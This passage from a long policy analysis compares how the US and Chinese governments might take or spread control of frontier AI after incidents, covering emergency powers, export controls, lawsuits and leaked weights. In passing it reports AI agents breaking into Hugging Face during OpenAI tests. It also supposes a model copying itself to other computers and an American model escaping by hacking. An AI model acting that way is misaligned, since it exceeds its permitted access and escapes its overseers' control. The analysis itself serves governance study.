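Most of the forecasts predicted more government control than has occurred. The companies still decide what to train, keep the weights and choose when to halt a system. The closest match among the written scenarios is the response to the hospital deaths in the follow-up to *AI 2027*, but even there Congress passes a law and federal staff join the companies. The accord creates committees, as the original *AI 2027* does, but they consist of the companies' own directors, with no government officials.

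The results only partly fit the hypothesis about incident types, which predicted that an accident would favour control by a technical regulator, or by nobody during a pause. OpenAI did pause, but no technical regulator gained authority, because none existed and Congress did not create one. The hypothesis also did not predict that an intelligence official would lead the response to accidents at private companies.

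That choice may have more to do with Clayton himself than with the intelligence agencies. He had been in the post for less than three months, after a Senate confirmation hearing on 15 July, and the other three leaders come from a consumer agency, the Pentagon and the civil service. The announcement does not move any decisions about frontier AI to the NSA or the CIA. The arrangement is presidential coordination chaired by an intelligence official. It could become control by the intelligence agencies if Clayton's staff started deciding which models companies could release, or if secrecy kept other departments out of those decisions.

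No national champion emerged either. Trump gave all six signatories the same commitments and deadlines, although they included direct competitors and a chipmaker that supplies much of the industry. The accord does require them to meet regularly and develop common standards, which is delicate because chatbot subscribers are suing four AI companies over an alleged agreement to slow development. The meetings might eventually support a consortium, but for now the arrangement is closer to a trade association.

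### Why a deadly incident could be different

None of these incidents is known to have killed or injured anyone, and the victims of the best-known one were companies. A president could therefore wait ten weeks without facing pressure from victims' families or a frightened public. After a deadly attack, officials would be under pressure to act within hours and would probably use existing binding powers. The June order is better evidence of how fast they can act, although it followed a warning rather than an accident.

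The companies had mostly stopped the immediate danger by the time officials responded. OpenAI could end its tests, and Anthropic could cut off internet access. If a model were still causing damage, or its developer could no longer stop it, a promise to hire an auditor would not help. Officials would need control over computers and networks, and they might take that control from cloud companies as well as the developer.

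The history of aviation security suggests that responses to milder incidents may not predict the response to a major one. Hijackers seized more than 100 American aircraft between 1968 and 1972, usually without killing anyone. The government responded in January 1973 by requiring airlines to screen every passenger. Airlines remained responsible for screening for almost 29 years, until Congress created the TSA to take it over after 9/11.

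The accord could affect who loses control after a deadly accident. If an auditor had approved a signatory company's controls, investigators might blame the auditor and the White House's reliance on self-policing. Officials would find it much easier to justify taking decisions away from the company if it had ignored the auditor or never finished the audit.

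## China compared with the United States

Chinese companies, like American ones, mostly decide for themselves what to train. But they must register a model and pass a security assessment before offering it to the Chinese public, whereas the American review of new models is voluntary. At the start of an AI emergency, the Chinese government would therefore have more power over its companies than the US government has over its own, and less need to improvise.

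### Who controls Chinese frontier AI now

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, enforces the main rules, which are the Interim Measures for generative AI services of August 2023. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2025) explains that a provider must show, among other things, that its model upholds core socialist values. A national standard lists 31 types of risk to test for, and most concern content, discrimination and individual rights rather than catastrophes. The Measures let regulators suspend a service in serious cases, but they do not cover models that the public cannot use. An internal test like the one in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face would therefore fall outside them.

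Beijing also influences companies in less formal ways, which the Cairo Review essay calls state steering. The government builds large computing platforms, buys AI services, sets technical standards and tells companies privately what it expects. State-owned enterprises are important customers and partners. Sheehan writes in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?* that real power lies with the Communist Party, which works through its own commissions and through party committees inside state organizations.

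| Decision | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to train | Companies | Companies, though the state influences who gets computing power |
| Whether to release | Companies, after a voluntary review | Companies, after compulsory registration and assessment |
| Who gets access | Companies, unless the Commerce Department intervenes | Companies, within limits that regulators set |
| Who keeps the weights | Companies | Companies, which publish many of them |
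| Who allocates computing power | Mostly cloud companies | Cloud companies and state computing projects |
| Who may halt a system | Companies, or Commerce in some cases | Companies or regulators |

The Chinese military's role is harder to judge. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI* describes military teams that look for commercial breakthroughs and connect them to military users. The Cairo Review essay finds no evidence that Chinese AI companies are deeply involved in military work, although American officials have accused DeepSeek of helping China's military. Even if that accusation is true, it does not show that generals decide what DeepSeek trains or releases.

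### Who would lead after an incident

At least seven bodies could claim the lead. The last column of the table is inferred from their existing work.

| Body | Present role in AI | When it would have the best claim |
|---|---|---|
| CAC | Registers public models and sets tests for them | A registered model caused the harm |
| National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) | Plans the economy and coordinates AI policy | The response requires computing power or several ministries |
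| Industry ministry | Sets industrial policy and technical standards | The incident hits factories or telecommunications |
| Science ministry | Funds research and advises party leaders | Leaders need to know where the technology is heading |
| Public security ministry | Polices cybercrime and network security | The suspects are criminals in China |
| State security ministry | Gathers intelligence and helps test for cyber vulnerabilities | Officials suspect a foreign government |
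| People's Liberation Army | Develops military uses | The incident threatens military systems or leads to war |

Chinese emergency plans mention AI but don't appear to put any one of these bodies in charge. In February 2025, the party's Central Committee and the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a new National Emergency Response Plan. Zhang and colleagues report that it lists "artificial intelligence security" with earthquakes and infectious diseases among the dangers that need mass monitoring and prevention. According to Chinascope's *The CCP Published “National Emergency Response Plan for Sudden Incidents”*, the plan sorts emergencies into natural disasters, accidents, public health emergencies and "social security" incidents such as crime and terrorism. AI is not one of these categories, so officials would first have to decide what kind of emergency they faced. They would probably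 treat an AI-designed virus as a public health emergency and a model that shut down a power station as an accident.

The division of labour is clearer for cyber incidents. Under a 2017 national plan, the CAC's office coordinates the response, the industry and public security ministries handle incidents in their own fields, and leaders can set up a national command for the most serious cases. Since November 2025, most network operators have had four hours to report a serious incident to their provincial cyberspace office. Operators of critical infrastructure have one hour to tell the police and the authority that supervises their sector. The industry ministry has its own plan for data breaches, under which companies report to industry regulators (Rajah & Tann Asia, 2024). The police might therefore be the first to hear about an attack on the power grid, and the CAC the first to hear about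 one on a chatbot company.

A national standards committee under the CAC published a non-binding emergency guide for generative AI in September 2025. It divides incidents into ten types and four levels of severity, and covers how companies should prepare, monitor, respond and recover. China added an article on AI to its Cybersecurity Law in October 2025, but Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance* notes that the article imposes no detailed duties and that the government has published no draft of a general AI law.

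The CAC seems most likely to lead at first if a civilian model caused the harm. It can suspend services, and it also serves as the office of a party commission chaired by Cai Qi, Xi Jinping's chief of staff. But its expertise is limited. For years it mainly tested models for politically sensitive content, although Sheehan reports that over the past two years it has started to deal with AI-enabled cyberattacks and risks from AI agents. Asia Society argues that no Chinese body combines skill in evaluating frontier models with authority over the security, industrial and military agencies. The United States also lacks such a body.

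After a grave incident, Xi and a few other party leaders would probably make the main decisions, whichever agency responded first. That would be executive control, exercised through the party instead of a president's office. But there is little evidence about how the system works internally. Sheehan describes parts of his account as informed speculation, and the government has never publicly confirmed the NDRC's coordinating role.

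### Steering before seizure

The Cairo Review essay argues that Beijing has less reason than Washington to seize an AI company because it can already get most of what it wants without doing so. Frontier companies also depend on engineers, commercial customers and freedom to experiment, all of which a takeover could damage. The essay gives five conditions under which Beijing would consider harder measures:

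- A company or model becomes indispensable but resists state guidance, especially on military, security or social matters.
- A serious safety or political incident occurs, such as AI-enabled hacking, help with a biological weapon, or sensitive information spreading beyond regulators' control.
- War or an acute crisis begins, for instance over Taiwan, or sanctions threaten China's access to computing power.
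- American or allied companies cross a dangerous threshold while China depends on private companies whose interests differ from the state's.
- Beijing loses control of computing power because leading companies rely on foreign clouds, offshore data centres or foreign capital.

Even then, according to the essay, Beijing would probably start with stricter licensing, a larger party presence inside companies, compulsory government access, controlled allocation of computing power and direct instructions. The government would take formal ownership of a company only if these measures failed, or if the company became both central and unmanageable.

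This account is plausible for ownership but less informative about control. A government that had access to a company's models, allocated its computers and told it what to do would make most of the six decisions, whoever owned the shares. A forecast that China will not nationalize an AI company could therefore be right even if the state had near-total control of one. The second condition also suggests that China has a lower threshold for action than the United States, because Beijing might treat a model that spreads forbidden political information as a security incident even if nobody was hurt.

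### What Beijing did to technology companies from 2020

The crackdown on large internet companies mostly supports the argument. In November 2020, regulators halted the public share sale of Ant Group, a financial technology company, two days before trading was due to start. Its founder, Jack Ma, had just criticized them in a speech. In April 2021, the competition regulator fined Ant's affiliate Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan, about $2.8 billion. That July, the CAC began a security review of the ride-hailing company Didi days after it listed in New York, then ordered app stores to remove its app.

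The state did not take over any of these companies. State-backed investors bought stakes of about 1% in subsidiaries of ByteDance and Alibaba, which gave them a say on the subsidiaries' boards. Beijing could also be very harsh without seizing companies. In 2021, it forced companies that tutored children in school subjects to become non-profits, which destroyed most of the industry's market value.

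Financial companies provide the best counterexamples. Chinese regulators took control of the private insurer Anbang in 2018, and of nine companies linked to Tomorrow Holdings in July 2020. They feared the companies' problems would spread, and they had legal procedures for taking over troubled financial institutions. If an AI company lost control of a model that was still causing damage, leaders might see it as more like Anbang than Alibaba. But China has no comparable procedure designed for AI companies.

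The crackdown may also have made Beijing more cautious about controlling technology companies. Sheehan writes that after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, the gap with the United States alarmed Chinese leaders, and they reconsidered the balance between controlling these companies and encouraging them. A leader who fears falling behind has a reason to let a company keep operating even if it caused an incident. The internet companies were mainly consumer businesses, so their treatment is an uncertain guide to how Beijing would treat a technology it considered vital to its security.

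### The Wenzhou train crash

The Chinese state was itself at fault when one high-speed train ran into another near the city of Wenzhou on 23 July 2011, killing 40 people. The Ministry of Railways both ran the trains and regulated their safety. A government investigation blamed badly designed signalling equipment and poor management, and criticized the ministry.

In March 2013, China's legislature approved a plan to abolish the Ministry of Railways. The transport ministry took over railway planning, a new agency within it took over safety regulation, and a state-owned company took over the trains and the debts. China responded to blame by dividing control, as the United States did when it broke up its offshore oil regulator, but every new holder was still part of the state.

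The crash was only one cause. The railways minister had lost his job over corruption five months earlier, the ministry owed more than 2 trillion yuan, and reformers had wanted to break it up for years. But the case suggests that an agency could lose power if it had approved or run a model that caused a disaster. The CAC is the most exposed to this risk because it registers models before their release.

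### The export controls proposed in October 2026

Beijing is already moving to restrict exports of model weights. On 16 October 2026, the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to China's list of banned or restricted exports. According to PBS News' *China says it will curb tech exports, including AI* (2026), the draft would ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of AI agents designed for uses such as national defence. It could restrict exports of models with at least 2 trillion parameters (individual weights) or with certain world-leading capabilities. Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max both exceed that size.

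The draft would not stop foreigners from using Chinese models through websites, apps or other online services. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft also exempts technology already in the public domain and promises simpler licensing for open-source exports. In June, by contrast, the US Commerce Department barred foreigners from any use of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

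If the rules take effect in this form, officials will share in deciding whether to publish the largest open-weight models, because anyone abroad can download them. Companies have had to register certain overseas transfers since the day the rules were proposed. DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open releases and overseas licensing by 22 October, according to a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster and cited in ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026). The speed suggests registration is not yet much of an obstacle.

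No disaster prompted the proposal. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* dates closed-door talks on the subject to June, with options from light registration to keeping the most capable models inside China. The commerce ministry said it wanted to prevent misuse, including by systems that write and modify malicious software. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) reports that Chinese officials describe the revision as routine and not aimed at any particular country. Competition with Washington is probably another motive. Whatever the motives, Beijing would already have a licensing system if an incident gave it a reason to be stricter.

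### How the two countries might respond

| Incident | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment accident at home | New duties for companies, or an emergency order if the harm continues | Suspended services, inspections and private instructions |
| Misuse of a domestic open-weight model | A criminal investigation and pressure to limit future releases | Police action and stricter licensing of weights |
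| Incident in the other country | Limits on Chinese models, and perhaps support for American companies | Closer steering, and perhaps a state-backed effort to catch up |

These are inferences, since neither country has yet had a deadly incident involving frontier AI.

#### An accident at home

The best Chinese evidence on accidents comes from OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that spread quickly through Chinese technology companies and local governments in early 2026. Zhang and colleagues report that central regulators restricted its use at state-owned enterprises and government agencies because of data security concerns. China's computer emergency team warned that the agent might misunderstand instructions and delete emails or important production data. The industry ministry's vulnerability database also issued a warning, and a state-backed industry alliance told users to monitor the agent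 and shut down abnormal behaviour.

Several Chinese bodies responded to OpenClaw at once, and the strictest measures limited what state institutions could use. The response did not take decisions away from a Chinese frontier developer, but OpenClaw was not a Chinese company's product and had not caused a disaster. After a serious accident with a domestic model, Chinese regulators could inspect the developer and suspend its service under existing law. American officials responded to the accidents of summer 2026 with voluntary pledges, partly because they had no regulator with these powers.

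Outsiders might learn much less about an AI accident in China than about one in the United States. After the 2011 Wenzhou train crash, workers buried part of a wrecked carriage beside the track, and propaganda officials told newspapers to limit their coverage. Furious posts on social media helped force an investigation, but the government controls online discussion more tightly today. Chinese AI companies also disclose little. Zhang and colleagues cite a survey in which only three of 13 developers had published their risk evaluation results. If the Communist Party could keep an accident quiet, it could take more control of the company without announcing the change. Independent courts, opposition politicians and journalists would have little chance to claim a share of that control.

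#### An attack with an open-weight model

Neither government could recall the weights after an attack that used an open-weight model. China's government could more easily find users inside the country, where online services must check people's identities, but someone running the model on a private computer could avoid those checks. The public security ministry would probably lead the search for the attackers, while the Cyberspace Administration of China and the commerce ministry restricted future releases.

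Such an attack would create a particular problem for China because open-weight models have helped its companies win customers abroad. Stricter controls might protect the public but take away one of the industry's main advantages. Some Chinese experts already worry about overreaction. The newsletter AI Safety in China quotes one who warns against using AI security as "an all-purpose justification" for treating civilian AI and open-source models as security matters.

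The United States has less to lose commercially than China from restricting open weights because its strongest models are closed. Washington might struggle to stop Americans from publishing weights at home, since export controls target foreigners and restricting publication raises free-speech questions. Officials would find restrictions easier to justify if the model were Chinese. The research company Trivium China observed in July that Washington was already moving to limit the spread of Chinese open-source models in the United States while Beijing moved to limit their spread abroad.

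#### An incident in the other country

An incident in one country could change who controls AI in another, even if it causes no damage there. The Cairo Review essay suggests that an American capability breakthrough may be the most important of its five conditions. An American accident would probably worry Beijing less than a breakthrough, and might strengthen officials who want closer supervision of Chinese companies. The hardest case would be an accident that revealed a breakthrough, such as an American model escaping by using hacking skills that no Chinese model had. Chinese leaders would then have reasons both to restrain their companies and to help them catch up.

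An accident in China would give American officials little reason to take control of American companies, which would not be at fault. The officials would more likely restrict Chinese models and offer American ones as a safer alternative. If the accident also showed that China had moved ahead, they might fund American developers and loosen the rules for them, as players did in RAND's exercise about a Chinese AGI programme.

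### When emergency measures look like preparation for war

According to the Cairo Review essay, the greatest danger is that each government mistakes the other's controls for a military build-up. Chinese analysts cite Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon and its engineers' work at the NSA as proof that Washington will not let private companies' principles limit its security policy. American analysts often assume that Chinese AI companies already effectively belong to the state. The essay argues that both views may be partly true but overlook how much the two governments have in common, since each depends on private companies it does not fully trust.

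An emergency would make this problem worse because the same measures can serve safety or war. A misalignment accident in one country could therefore lead to military control of frontier AI in both. Suppose a model at a laboratory in Shanghai starts copying itself to other computers. Beijing cuts off foreign customers, moves the weights to a guarded site, reserves computing power for the investigation and forbids engineers to travel. American intelligence sees a frontier company closed to outsiders and under military guard. The Pentagon asks for similar control over an American company in case China is preparing an attack. Beijing then sees the American project and has a reason to keep its own emergency measures after the original danger has passed.

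A warning from Beijing might prevent this, and the two governments agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents when Xi visited Washington in September 2026. They also agreed to hold further talks in November. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026) reports that they agreed to sign a memorandum on military crisis communications as well. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) shows that the two sides' statements on AI were almost identical, except that the White House called it "Super Intelligence".

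The channel's practical value is still doubtful. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements did not explain who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. A government may also hesitate to reveal an accident that exposes a weakness or a secret capability. The two governments' record is not encouraging either. At AI talks in 2024, the Americans raised China's misuse of AI and the Chinese objected to controls on chips, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*.

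The officials who would take a call from the other government do not control their own country's security services. Asia Society points out that China's foreign ministry can negotiate but cannot direct the Cyberspace Administration of China, the security ministries or the army. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leads on the American side, but his department does not run the NSA or the Pentagon. Either side's diplomats could therefore honestly promise that an emergency measure was defensive without knowing what their own security services planned to do next.

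## Scenarios in which an incident disperses control

An emergency usually gives a government reasons to centralize decisions about frontier AI. But an attempt to do so may fail, and the same incident may give other bodies a claim to some of those decisions. Five routes to dispersed control seem plausible.

| Route | Incident that favours it | Time it needs | What it spreads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers switch to open-weight and foreign models | A misuse scare that leads Washington to restrict American models | Days to months | Access |
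| Congress, courts, states and auditors gain power | Harm caused by the government or its favoured company | Weeks for an inquiry, years for new laws | Authority over release, use and halting |
| Lawsuits, insurers and antitrust law constrain companies | An accident with identifiable victims and a company that can pay | Years | Authority over release and halting |
| Somebody leaks a leading model's weights | Theft or an insider's leak | Hours | Access and custody |
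| Other countries build their own systems | An American cut-off, or an American accident that hurts foreigners | Years | The power to build, if it works |

Access to models can spread much faster than the power to build them. A hospital that downloads an open-weight model decides who uses its copy and when to switch it off, and no foreign government can take that copy away. But the hospital has no say in what the developer trains next and could not train a comparable model itself.

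### Customers who switch models

The June 2026 order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 looked like a good test of the Cairo Review essay's warning that American restrictions could push customers towards Chinese open-weight models. *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* (Gordon, 2026) reported that shares in the Chinese developer z.ai rose by more than 30% on the following Monday. The company had just released an open-weight model and was contrasting it with frontier models that can suddenly become unavailable.

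Use of open-weight models has grown quickly since then. Analysts measure it in tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write:

- On a gateway that thousands of businesses use to reach AI models, run by the software company Databricks, open-weight models' share of tokens rose from 7.3% in July to 30.9% in November, according to Blake (2026), in *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises*.
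- On a similar service from Vercel, a cloud company, they handled 56% of tokens in August, their first majority (Kitson (2026), in *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*).
- On OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, the six Chinese models among the nine most used handled 111 trillion tokens in the week to 22 November, and the three American ones 19 trillion (Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter*).

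These figures are weak evidence that the order caused the shift. Chinese models took the lead on OpenRouter in the week ending 3 May, almost six weeks before the order, and Anthropic had restored Fable 5 before the rise that Databricks recorded. Each service's figures also cover only its own traffic.

Better models and lower prices are a simpler explanation. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues wrote in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (August 2026) that recent open-weight models could do many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's revenue. Gordon put the price of a million output tokens at $3.48 for DeepSeek's V4 Pro and $50 for Fable 5. The order may still have persuaded some companies to prepare a substitute. Futurum Group analysts pointed out in *The US Just Switched Off Anthropic’s Frontier Model* that a business tied to one closed model now faced a documented risk of losing it.

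The report *2026* (2026) by Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic, found that open models' share of business use rose from 11% to 19% in a year, but they attracted only 4% of spending. The frontier laboratories' share of spending rose from 50% to 69%. That income helps pay for the next round of training, so the ability to build frontier AI could become more concentrated even as access spreads.

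Customers who switch may also come to depend on a few Chinese companies. Chinese models received 89% of American businesses' spending on open models, and Moonshot's Kimi alone received 61%, according to a Chinese newspaper's account of the Menlo report (岳, 2026, *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍！*). Beijing could use its proposed export licences to block these companies' future releases, but not to withdraw the weights people already have.

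The US government could also try to stop its own citizens from switching. It debated a ban in summer 2026 and decided against it, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), but officials might decide differently after a deadly attack with an open-weight model. However, restricting one model achieves little once people can download an equally good one, as ministers found in the European exercises.

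### When the government is at fault

Officials who cause a disaster are in a weak position to ask for more power. If an intelligence agency's model broke into American companies' computers, or a national champion's model killed people after officials had waived its safety tests, Congress would have reason to investigate the executive branch as well as the developer.

The best American precedent is the period after Watergate. In June 1972, men working for President Nixon's re-election campaign broke into the Democratic Party's offices, and in August 1974 Nixon resigned over the cover-up. That December, the New York Times reported that the CIA had illegally spied on opponents of the Vietnam War. Five weeks later, the Senate created a committee under Senator Frank Church to investigate the intelligence agencies.

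The Church Committee found that the FBI had tried to disrupt civil rights and anti-war groups, and that the NSA had for years obtained copies of international telegrams from American companies. The Senate set up a permanent intelligence committee in 1976, and the House followed in 1977. In 1978, Congress passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which required agencies to get a warrant from a special court for most wiretapping of foreign agents inside the United States. These changes gave legislators and judges a share of decisions that presidents and agency heads had previously made alone.

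Many of the abuses were old by then; the telegram programme dated from 1945. Congress acted in the mid-1970s because journalists had published evidence that was hard to deny, Watergate had discredited the presidency, and voters had just given the Democrats large majorities in Congress. The Vietnam War was ending and relations with the Soviet Union had improved, so senators could examine the agencies' secrets with less fear of helping an enemy.

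An AI incident would be most likely to have a similar effect if officials were clearly at fault, the danger had passed and the president's opponents controlled at least one chamber. An accident inside a government project could meet those conditions, but a continuing foreign attack would not, because Congress would be reluctant to weaken the agencies fighting it.

The slow pace of reform is a serious objection to this route. The 1978 surveillance law came almost four years after the newspaper story, and a president could control many AI releases by order in that time. Some of the reforms also failed under pressure. After 9/11, President Bush had the NSA intercept some Americans' international communications without the warrants the law required. Congress revised the law in 2008 to allow much of this surveillance and to give telephone companies that had helped immunity from lawsuits.

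IEEPA, which presidents now use for most sanctions, came out of the same effort to limit emergency powers. Congress originally kept the right to end an emergency without the president's signature, but the Supreme Court ruled that kind of veto unconstitutional in 1983. A restraint that Congress writes after an AI accident could likewise become a source of presidential power.

States can act sooner because they do not need Congress. According to Rike and Buchanan (2026), in *AI to ROI News & Analysis*, California sued OpenAI in November over the Hugging Face break-in, about four months after it happened. A settlement or court order could give state officials some say over how OpenAI tests its models. Congress could end that influence by passing a law that overrides the states. The industry would have good reason to request such a law if several states made conflicting demands.

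### Courts, insurers and antitrust law

Lawsuits disperse control because no single official decides whether to bring them. After an accident, thousands of victims, customers and shareholders could sue in different courts. Their lawyers could demand internal documents, and a judge could order a company to change a dangerous product.

Insurers can impose conditions before anything goes wrong. In the nineteenth century, the Hartford Steam Boiler company sent engineers to inspect the boilers it insured. An AI insurer could similarly refuse to cover a developer that did not let outsiders test its models. Shared liability could also give developers a reason to inspect one another, as it did for members of the nuclear industry's own safety body. But insurers might exclude the largest AI risks because they have no record of past losses on which to base prices.

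These pressures work best after an accident with limited damage and an obvious culprit. After a catastrophe, Congress may protect companies it considers essential. The law that gave airlines financial aid after 9/11 also limited their liability for the attacks to the amount of insurance they carried.

Antitrust law also affects whether the leading companies could control frontier AI together. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay urging the whole industry to slow down for safety. Elon Musk, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued them in federal court in California, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). The plaintiffs say an agreement to "pace the frontier" (quoted in Law360's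 *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*) would make their subscriptions less valuable.

The plaintiffs accept that any company may slow down by itself and object only to companies doing so together, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). They will probably have to prove an agreement, since rivals can say similar things in public without making one. To show that coordination started earlier, they cite a July statement in which senior employees of several laboratories described intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

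If the plaintiffs win, the leading companies would need official permission to pause together after an accident without legal risk. Otherwise, each would have to decide separately, which would keep control dispersed but make a pause less likely, because the first company to stop would fall behind the others. Even an unresolved lawsuit may make companies' lawyers cautious about safety talks.

The suit could also strengthen the executive branch. Amodei asked the government for a narrow waiver for safety conversations, although Altman replied that the work didn't have to wait for one. If companies can coordinate only under a voluntary agreement that the president has approved through the Defense Production Act, the president can set conditions on what they agree to. Antitrust law would then have prevented a private cartel by giving the White House a say in any joint arrangement.

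### Stolen or leaked weights

Once someone publishes a model's weights, no government or company can restore exclusive control of it. In February 2023, Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted them online. Outside developers quickly built their own versions. Meta could not retrieve the copies, but it alone still decided what the next LLaMA would be.

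A secret theft disperses control much less than a public leak. If a foreign intelligence service steals the weights and keeps them to itself, the model has two holders instead of one, and both may guard it closely. Control spreads widely only if the thief publishes or sells copies.

Running a leaked frontier model would still require expensive hardware, but many organizations could afford it. Suppose the model has 2 trillion parameters and its new users compress each one to half a byte. The file then takes up one terabyte, which fits in the memory of a single server with eight of the best AI chips. Universities, criminal groups and most governments could buy or rent such a server.

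The advantage from a leaked model might not last long. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long ago a publicly available closed model first matched an open-weight model's score on a general index. On 3 December, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open-weight model, was 93 days behind by this measure, and Amazon's Ergo, the leading American one, was 177 days behind. If the 93-day lag held, a leak of the best public closed model would give the world roughly what it could download three months later anyway. The lag in hacking ability is six to seven months, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. A leak of an unreleased model could matter much more.

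A leak could disperse control of one model but concentrate control of its successor, because officials would probably respond by guarding the next model more closely. In *AI 2027*, the theft of OpenBrain's weights leads the White House to put military and intelligence staff inside the company.

### Countries that want their own systems

The June order gave allied governments a reason to doubt American suppliers. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) reported that the order covered citizens of both allied and rival countries. By contrast, institutions in about 15 countries had received access to the earlier Mythos model. Paul Triolo, a consultant whom Gordon interviewed, said the order was the first time a government had ordered a developer to restrict a particular model by nationality.

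Some countries were already trying to depend less on American AI. South Korea had a state-backed competition to develop Korean-language models, and after the order, the founder of Upstage, a Korean start-up, called for as much self-reliance as possible. According to Mozilla, a public consortium in Switzerland has trained a national model on public supercomputers and published its weights, data and training code. Futurum Group says European buyers were becoming more interested in locally controlled AI before June, so the order probably strengthened an existing trend.

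Distrust does not always lead to self-reliance. Japan responded by suggesting that it might turn to OpenAI for help with cyberdefence, which would replace one American supplier with another. A country that needs protection from AI-enabled hacking now cannot wait years for a domestic model, and Anthropic's models were available again after 18 days. A longer cut-off, or a second one, would strengthen the case for paying for a domestic model.

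Foreign governments also have influence through the chip supply. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Taiwan's TSMC makes most of those chips. If an American AI accident badly damaged Europe, the Dutch government could threaten to withhold equipment until it got a say over future training. The United States could retaliate, since ASML depends on American parts. Still, withholding equipment is one of the few ways an ally could influence frontier development without building a rival model.

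### Why the power to build spreads slowly

Most organizations that can use a frontier model can't afford to train one. Menlo Ventures estimated that companies were spending on model development at an annual rate of $102.5 billion, according to 岳. Some organizations struggle even to run open models, and developers in Mozilla's survey cited computing and infrastructure costs more often than any other obstacle.

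The United States can also limit foreign rivals' access to chips. Rike and Buchanan report that in November the country closed a loophole that had let Chinese companies use Nvidia chips. If that slows Moonshot's training, customers who switched to Kimi would keep the version they had but wait longer for a better one.

Open-weight developers may also learn from the closed models they compete with. Anthropic and OpenAI have accused Chinese laboratories of training on their models' answers. If this training helps much, the American government would slow open-weight developers, as well as inconvenience customers, by withdrawing the country's best closed models from public use.

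In an emergency, it matters more whether an organization can build AI systems or only has access to them. Officials who need to find software flaws within days will turn to whoever has the best model and enough computers to run many copies of it. Auditors, judges and foreign ministries cannot supply either. Control therefore seems more likely to disperse after the immediate danger has passed, or when the government wants to stop a system and several bodies can each refuse permission to restart it.

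### Whether forecasters overlook dispersal

Most forecasts of control after an incident are not designed to detect whether it would be spread among several institutions. Traders in the prediction markets bet on whether the government will take over a company. The IAPS workshop's 66% chance of no government-led project covers both unchanged private control and outcomes in which courts, states or auditors share the decisions. RAND's players included no judge or state attorney general.

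A secret takeover of very capable AI could do enormous and permanent harm, so writers have good reason to study seizures of control. But their focus makes seizure look more common than it would in a random sample of possible futures. A takeover is also easier to describe because it has a date and a few main actors, whereas control may disperse through 20 lawsuits, three state laws and thousands of downloads.

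Some forecasters consider dispersal. In the follow-up to *AI 2027*, a model publishes its own weights and allied countries get votes on a committee. In RAND's scenario of a worldwide halt, several actors have a part in stopping development. In Intelligence Rising, teams that could neither build nor govern advanced AI made little difference. Dispersal may therefore be rare in forecasts partly because forecasters have made a reasonable judgement about who has computers and legal authority, not just because they overlooked it.

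Forecasters could test for dispersal by asking, for example, whether any body independent of both the developer and the president will have legal power to block the release of an American frontier model by the end of 2028. They might also ask whether any company outside the United States and China will train a model that trails the frontier by no more than three months. The first question measures legal authority and the second measures the ability to build such models, and an incident could easily change one without the other.
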